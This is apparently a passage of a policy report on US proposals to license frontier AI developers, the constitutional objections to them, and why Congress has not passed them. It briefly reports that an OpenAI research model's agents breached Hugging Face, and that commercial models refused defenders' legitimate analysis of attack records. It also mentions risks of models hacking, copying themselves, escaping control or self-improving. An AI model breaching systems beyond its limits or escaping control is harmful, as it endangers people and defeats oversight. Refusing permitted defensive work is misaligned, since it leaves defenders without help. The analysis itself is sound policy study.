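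Microsoft's 2023 plan fits this second concern, since Microsoft would have been one of the few companies ready to run a licensed data center. Altman's change of position fits it less well, because OpenAI would have had a reason to keep asking for a license if it had expected one to protect it from competitors. The first kind of capture therefore looks more likely, especially because an agency would depend on developers for information and hire from the same small group of experts. Published standards, independent evaluators, and the 2024 model law's ban on senior officials owning stock in AI companies would reduce the risk.

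The government has also begun to control releases without a licensing law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration has created a "de facto licensing regime" for frontier models. It cites the June export controls on Mythos and Fable, which forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from the public ten days after the president's order ruled out mandatory licensing. The think tank objects that the president took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. A statute with published conditions and a right of appeal would be better. But the episode shows how suddenly officials can take a product off the market, and a licensing law would give them firmer legal authority to do so.

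### Costs to start-ups, open models, privacy and competition with China

Supporters say that a compute threshold would affect very few companies. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation*, only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each does so once or twice a year. Opponents answer that the next serious competitor would also have to cross the threshold, with less money and fewer lawyers than the companies already above it.

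Waiting for a permit may cost a newcomer more than the paperwork does. Suppose Northmere has already rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each when it applies, and the agency takes 60 days to decide. The idle chips would cost $288 million, twice the rent for the 30-day training run. Northmere could apply before renting anything, but it might then have trouble raising money or reserving chips. Google could use its chips for other work in the meantime. A short deadline for the agency's decision would help new companies more than lower fees would.

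California protects small companies in another way, by exempting developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue from SB 53. A revenue exemption works for a disclosure law, but it would be a mistake in a license meant to prevent catastrophes, because a start-up can raise enough money to train a dangerous model before it earns any revenue.

The dispute over open models is harder to settle. Supporters of licensing stress that nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, while supporters of open models argue that secrecy also makes people less safe. After the July breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

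Commercial frontier models had just refused to help his company, Hugging Face, analyze records of the attack because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to the trade publication Forkast. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. If a US license had discouraged American companies from publishing open models, defenders would have depended even more on Chinese ones, which attackers could also download.

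This is a good argument against banning open models, but it doesn't show that every model should be open. Defenders could also get special access to closed models, if developers could quickly check who they were. A license could delay the open release of a particularly dangerous model while software companies fixed the flaws it could exploit. Since open models tend to catch up within about a year, the delay would help mainly if defenders used the time well.

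How much privacy people would lose depends on how long training thresholds keep working. Checking the identity of a few very large customers would affect almost no ordinary users. But if people could get dangerous results from small models, or by running a model for longer, officials would want to monitor how people use AI. Ansari notes that watching individual requests intrudes on users' privacy in a way that watching training runs does not. He also examined twenty methods for monitoring or controlling models in use and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state. The public could therefore lose a lot of privacy without gaining much protection from the most dangerous adversaries.

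The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for removing "red tape and onerous regulation" as part of a strategy to win what the administration sees as a race with China. The Center for AI Policy argued in 2023 that a country that rushed ahead carelessly could lose to AI itself. It supported export controls partly because American companies could more easily cooperate on safety if Chinese developers were not close behind. Barnett accepts that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and thinks lasting restraint would require international verification.

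The proposals differ greatly in how much of America's lead over China they would use up. A 60-day review would use up little of it if developers could prepare their next project while they waited. The Sanders-Casar pause, which has no fixed end, could use up all of it. Neither would bind Chinese developers. A narrow license with fast decisions might do more good than harm if it secured the most capable models against theft and accidents. The case for an open-ended pause depends much more on reaching an agreement with China.

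### The constitutional objections

Free-speech lawyers object to licensing as a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. FIRE, a free-speech organization, says the First Amendment applies to AI much as it does to the printing press and the camera. It adds that existing laws cover many of the harms that worry lawmakers, such as fraud. The government could not require a license to own a printing press, so the dispute is over whether an AI model is enough like one.

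Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They think it probably also protects the text a model produces, because people use the model as a tool for their own speech. They conclude that restricting the release of open models, or online access to closed ones, would be a prior restraint by an agency. Scher works at MIRI, which favors much stricter limits on AI, so the conclusion goes against his employer's policy goals. In a notice for Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the same project under another title, MIRI says that the subject is outside its expertise and that the analysis is only a starting point.

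Courts allow some prior restraints. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case on film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and prove its case there. The 2024 model law would instead require the developer to appeal a refusal, and the reviews and appeal under S. 5616 could take more than nine months. Both would risk being struck down if a court applied *Freedman* strictly. The Supreme Court has been more lenient with permits that do not depend on what anyone says, such as those for large events in a park. A license that depended on whether a model could hack computers or copy itself would therefore be easier to defend than one that depended on the information in its answers.

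The law professor Peter Salib argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that AI outputs are not anyone's protected speech, which would give lawmakers "significant, but not limitless, discretion" over AI safety. He presents this as a challenge to an emerging consensus among scholars, so Congress could not count on judges agreeing with him. Choosing disclosure rules over a license would not entirely remove the First Amendment risk. LawAI warns that courts may also review laws that force companies to publish information.

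The speech objection is weaker against a license to train, and weaker still against duties on compute suppliers. Training a model communicates nothing to the public, and renting out chips is an ordinary business transaction. Opponents could argue that a law can restrict speech by burdening the materials used to produce it, and cite the 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The government would answer that AI chips have many uses besides speech and that the rule was aimed at physical dangers. No court has had to decide the question, because Congress has never enacted such a license.

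A carefully written licensing law would probably survive a separate objection, that Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency. The Supreme Court requires only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and in 2025 it rejected such a challenge to the fund that subsidizes phone and internet service.

Courts are more likely to read an agency's powers narrowly. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic importance, and since 2024 judges have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher also stress that an agency's authority must come from Congress. The Sanders-Casar bill would be open to such a challenge because it leaves much of the charter system to the new department. A duty to refuse customers would also be open to challenge if officials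 added it through the conditions of a hardware permit or a charter. Congress could avoid most of that risk by writing the duty into the law.

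## Why none of the proposals became law

Congress has never voted on a license for AI developers, and few of its members have asked it to. Only one of the proposals for such a license, the Sanders-Casar bill, has been introduced in Congress, with 102 days left in the current Congress.

### How far each proposal got

| Proposal | License for developers | Furthest point by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
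| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | Yes | Outline only; the senators' later bill had no license |
| Center for AI Policy's model laws, 2024 and 2025 | Yes | Complete texts without a sponsor |
| Romney group's framework, April 2024 | Yes, for release | Outline only; the group's own bill dropped the license |
| Romney group's bill (S. 5616) | No | Introduced December 19, 2024; died January 3, 2025 |
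| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | No | In committee since September 29, 2025 |
| Sanders's data-center moratorium (S. 4214) | No | In committee since March 25, 2026 |
| Sanders-Casar bill (S. 5493) | Yes | Introduced September 23, 2026; in committee |

*Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, a page from the American Institute of Physics, lists only one entry for S. 5616, the bill's introduction.

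Most bills never become law. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers a selection of AI bills, listed 23 under "Restrictions on Developers and Deployers" in mid-2026. Only one, a package on children's online safety, had passed either chamber.

Bills much milder than a licensing law have also stalled. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act would write the government's AI testing center into law without requiring companies to submit their models to it. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version in July 2024, but neither chamber passed it that year. Two years later its text appeared in a much larger draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If Congress could not pass a bill without mandatory testing, the licensing proposals probably had little chance, whatever their drafting flaws.

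### Timing and the Senate's roadmap

S. 5616 had only 15 days to pass, including Christmas and New Year, and Romney retired from the Senate on the day it expired. The Sanders-Casar bill has had longer, but an election campaign took up much of the autumn.

Lack of time is a poor explanation for the other failures. Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework almost 16 months before the 118th Congress ended, and the Center for AI Policy had about nine months to find a sponsor for its first model law. Congress has had more than a year to act on S. 2938.

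A process run by the Senate's leaders took up part of 2023 and 2024. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young held nine forums with experts and executives in late 2023. They published their conclusions in a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on May 15, 2024, a month after Romney's group sent them its framework. The roadmap called for spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defense and left new rules to the Senate's committees.

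The roadmap neither adopted licensing nor ruled it out. It asked the committees to decide when the government should require an evaluation of a model before release. That left room for a review like the one in S. 5616, but the committees had less than eight months, including a presidential election, to turn the request into law. The House was no more eager to require licenses. In December 2024, two days before Romney introduced S. 5616, a House task force on AI recommended moving in small steps and relying on regulators that already knew their industries.

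The roadmap's main effect was probably to deny licensing the support of Senate leaders when public interest was high. A bill can still advance without that support, but its sponsors have to persuade a committee chair to schedule time for it.

### Lobbying and election money

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate to create a federal license and Microsoft published a plan for two, but no senator introduced a bill for any of them that year. Industry opposition therefore can't fully explain why none was introduced.

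Companies had considerable influence on the details of the proposals. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted more than 450 organizations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. Many of them cared about copyright, government contracts or research money and had no view on licensing. The clearest sign of influence is that the Romney group dropped its proposed license after hearing from the technology industry, among others, though the senators did not say who prompted which changes.

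Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million for election spending. By then S. 5616 was dead and the Center for AI Policy had closed. The money may have discouraged members of Congress from supporting S. 2938, which Hawley introduced a month later, but nobody can know who would otherwise have cosponsored it. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules.

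By 2026 industry groups were resisting rules far weaker than a license. Two House members released a bipartisan draft based on disclosure and audits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but also reported that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed it. Industry blocked the draft more easily because civil society and labor groups did not support it.

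### The change of president

The 2023 framework, the first model law and S. 5616 all failed before President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. President Biden had relied on voluntary promises from companies and an executive order requiring reports, and his administration did not push for a licensing bill. Republicans also controlled the House during his last two years in office, so a bill would have needed votes from both parties.

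Trump's return to office affected the later proposals more. He revoked Biden's order on his first day, and his own order of June 2026 ruled out mandatory licensing. Unless he changed his mind, Congress would need two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to enact the Sanders-Casar bill.

The Trump administration has become less hostile to federal control of AI than in 2025. It used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, and in September 2026 the White House was considering whether to make voluntary safety promises binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). A president who wants such powers may still prefer to use them without a statute limiting them.

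### The dispute over state laws

Since 2025 the hardest question in Congress has been whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. AI companies prefer one federal standard to a different law in each state. Many safety advocates and state officials don't want to trade existing state laws for a federal one that might be weaker.

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because senators who had worked for the provision, including Ted Cruz of Texas, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, objected to blocking state laws before Congress had passed its own protections. Her 2026 draft bill, which combines preemption of state laws with the testing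 program from S. 2938, is consistent with that position.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a shorter freeze on state AI laws. On June 4, 2026, they and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said in a document that the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft does not distinguish this from preemption.

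Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". His group was already running advertisements against it in Massachusetts. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preemption. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three of its six sponsors were Democrats.

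Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, explains much of the deadlock since 2024. Companies have little reason to support a federal safety bill without it, such as S. 2938, which would have models tested but leave state laws in place. Many of the groups that want safety rules won't support a bill that includes it. Preemption does not explain the failures of 2023 and 2024, because no state had yet enacted a law on frontier models.

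### Supporters who wanted different laws

People who thought the government should control frontier AI also disagreed about how to do it. Gary Marcus wanted a government agency for AI but opposed the Sanders-Casar ban, and the Alliance for Secure AI declined to endorse the ban. MIRI considered the Romney group's framework too weak in several respects, while the Center for AI Policy applauded the weaker bill that followed.

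In 2026 members of Congress worked on more alternatives. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, a House bill proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning a Human Control Over AI Act, which would add criminal penalties and ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, citing CNBC). Senate negotiators were working on their own draft at the same time.

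Hawley and Blumenthal also divided their efforts among several AI bills. Steptoe's list includes their joint bill on age checks for chatbots and a bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin (S. 2937) that would make AI companies liable for harm. Neither bill would require a license. Hawley and Blumenthal also sponsored a testing bill, S. 2938.

The divisions among supporters were mostly between people outside Congress, or between members whose bills included no license. One willing member could have introduced the Center for AI Policy's text, whatever the other supporters thought. The simplest explanation for the lack of a licensing bill before September 2026 is that almost no member wanted to sponsor one. Lobbying, preemption and rivalry among supporters better explain why Congress also failed to pass weaker rules.

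### The AI measures that did advance

In June 2026, Steptoe listed only one AI bill as enacted, the *Take It Down Act*, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The House had passed it 409 to 2.

The Take It Down Act was easier to support than a licensing law. It deals with harm that has already happened to identifiable people. Platforms must respond to removal requests, but they do not have to ask for permission in advance. An existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission, enforces the removal rule. Members of Congress did not have to judge forecasts about what future models could do or decide who in government was qualified to evaluate those models.

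The contrast is even clearer for data centers. In September 2026 the House passed the *Ratepayer Protection Act* by 417 votes to 3, according to *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades* (Hale, 2026). The bill responds to fears that households will pay for the power that AI companies need. The Associated Press reported that state utility regulators would have to consider, but not adopt, a standard for charging data centers the full cost of new power.

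The vote shows that members of both parties will regulate AI data centers when voters can see the cost on their utility bills. It is weak evidence of whether they would require data-center owners to check their customers, because the legislation places duties on utility regulators and concerns electricity prices. It would not stop a data center from renting all its chips to an unlicensed developer.

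*AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on rules for AI models themselves was likely soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that eleven AI bills had cleared committees over the summer without reaching the House floor.

### The FRONTIER Act: a license for auditors

After the reaction to their June draft, Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the part on frontier models and introduced it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. The same four colleagues joined them. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by early September.

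Developers would not need a license to train or release a model. The bill would instead license the organizations that audit the largest developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts their developers into three tiers, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Size over the past three years | Main duties |
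|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Register; publish a safety plan that meets federal minimum standards; hire an auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed organization to assess continuously whether its safety measures are good enough |

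The auditors in the last row, rather than the AI developers, would need a license in the strict sense, issued by a new under secretary of commerce. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods, and the under secretary could reject the application. The under secretary would have to revoke the license of an auditor that misled the government or whose methods became obsolete. An auditor could also lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

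The auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard similar to the one Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023. Unlike the agency he wanted, they could not hold up a release. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A preliminary order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only by making a new finding. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, whereas under a licensing system that burden falls on the company.

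This power is broader than the one in S. 5616, which covers only release, but the conditions for using it are strict. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face breach caused far less harm than that. Officials could have argued that it revealed a larger danger, but a court might not have agreed. The bill's incident reports would have been more useful, since loss of control over a covered model is reportable even if nobody is hurt. If OpenAI's research model was above the threshold for covered models, the company would arguably have had to tell the government before the agents reached Hugging Face.

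S. 5616 left open whether to count the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts it, but lets the under secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. Under the same provision, the threshold should be at the level that best captures dangerous models. If better algorithms made it possible to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the under secretary would need a new law to lower the threshold.

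Suppose Northmere, an invented company, rents 100,000 chips for its 30-day training run and has almost no revenue. It would be in the lowest tier, however much money it had raised from investors, so it would not have to register, notify anyone before training, or hire an auditor. Its cloud provider would have no duties, because the summary lists none for chip sellers, cloud companies or data-center owners. An emergency order to Northmere could stop its work, but officials might not know about the run until the company published its report.

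The June draft did no more to make suppliers screen their customers. DLA Piper lists data-center energy efficiency among the subjects the draft took from other bills, but that is unrelated to who uses the machines.

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law more narrowly than the draft. States could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks, but could still regulate how people use AI and protect children. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Because the provision refers to duties on developers, a state could apparently still require cloud providers to check their customers, as California's SB 1047 would have done. The summary doesn't mention an end date, whereas the draft's freeze would have lasted three years.

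These changes won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent auditing of AI companies, said the narrower preemption and strong audits "should inspire confidence", according to Capitol Releases. Carson's group, ARI, was less satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it still objected to preemption and pointed out that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. A section of the June draft would have protected them from retaliation.

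ARI's complaint about whistleblowers is important because the system depends heavily on what companies tell their auditors. The very large developers would choose and hire their own auditors, as public companies do with accountants. The threat of losing a license gives an auditor good reason to report the problems it finds, but it may not find problems that a company doesn't disclose.

### Anthropic's draft: a court decides

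On October 16, 2026, Politico published Anthropic's own bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a license. The government would have to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

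The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary of commerce stop a model and defend the decision afterward, whereas under Anthropic's draft, Northmere could keep its model running until a judge ruled against it. Courts can issue temporary orders within a day or so when the evidence is ready, but officials who had just learned of a dangerous model might not have that evidence. However, a law that requires the government to go to court first would be less vulnerable to a free-speech challenge based on *Freedman v. Maryland*.

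The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The reported terms cover models, evaluators and state laws, but include no duties for compute suppliers. Anthropic rents most of its chips from Amazon and Google, so it has no obvious reason to ask Congress for such duties.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism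 and police yourselves."

The White House has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may have little to measure the companies against when they start.

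The accord is the only one of these alternatives that compute suppliers have joined. The six companies that joined include Nvidia, which sells chips, and Google and SpaceX, which rent them out, but not Amazon or Microsoft. Their promises concern their own controls and do not require them to identify their customers, report large training runs or turn anyone away.

The accord probably made a licensing law less likely in the short run. Members of Congress who were unsure about regulation could say they wanted to see whether the audits worked. If a company breaks its promises, the audits could give supporters of binding rules better evidence than they have had so far.

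### After the November 2026 elections

S. 2938, the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar bill will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. In the few weeks that remain, Congress could add a short provision to a larger bill that it has to finish, but a new department or a licensing system is much too large and disputed to be added this way.

Casar has already narrowed his focus to recursive self-improvement (RSI). Three days after the November 3 elections, he posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released on November 11, he said that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the new Congress and might even attract Republicans, Reason reported. He argued that until people have better control of the situation, they "cannot just allow RSI to go unabated".

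A bill like that could avoid several disputes that a charter system would cause. It might not need a new department, and companies could still sell and improve models by other means. Khanna's plan has nearly the same aim, so the two House Democrats could work together or compete for the same supporters.

A ban on AI self-improvement would be difficult to write because AI developers already use their models to write code and run experiments. Congress would have to decide how much human involvement separates ordinary research from self-improvement. When asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Sanders-Casar bill, which does not define the term.

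Compute suppliers would be of limited help in enforcing such a ban. A cloud provider might notice that Northmere was running thousands of experiments, but its meters would show the same usage whether a person or a model had designed the experiments. Officials would need a whistleblower or access to Northmere's own records.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even a narrow bill would need support from both parties. It would then need President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.
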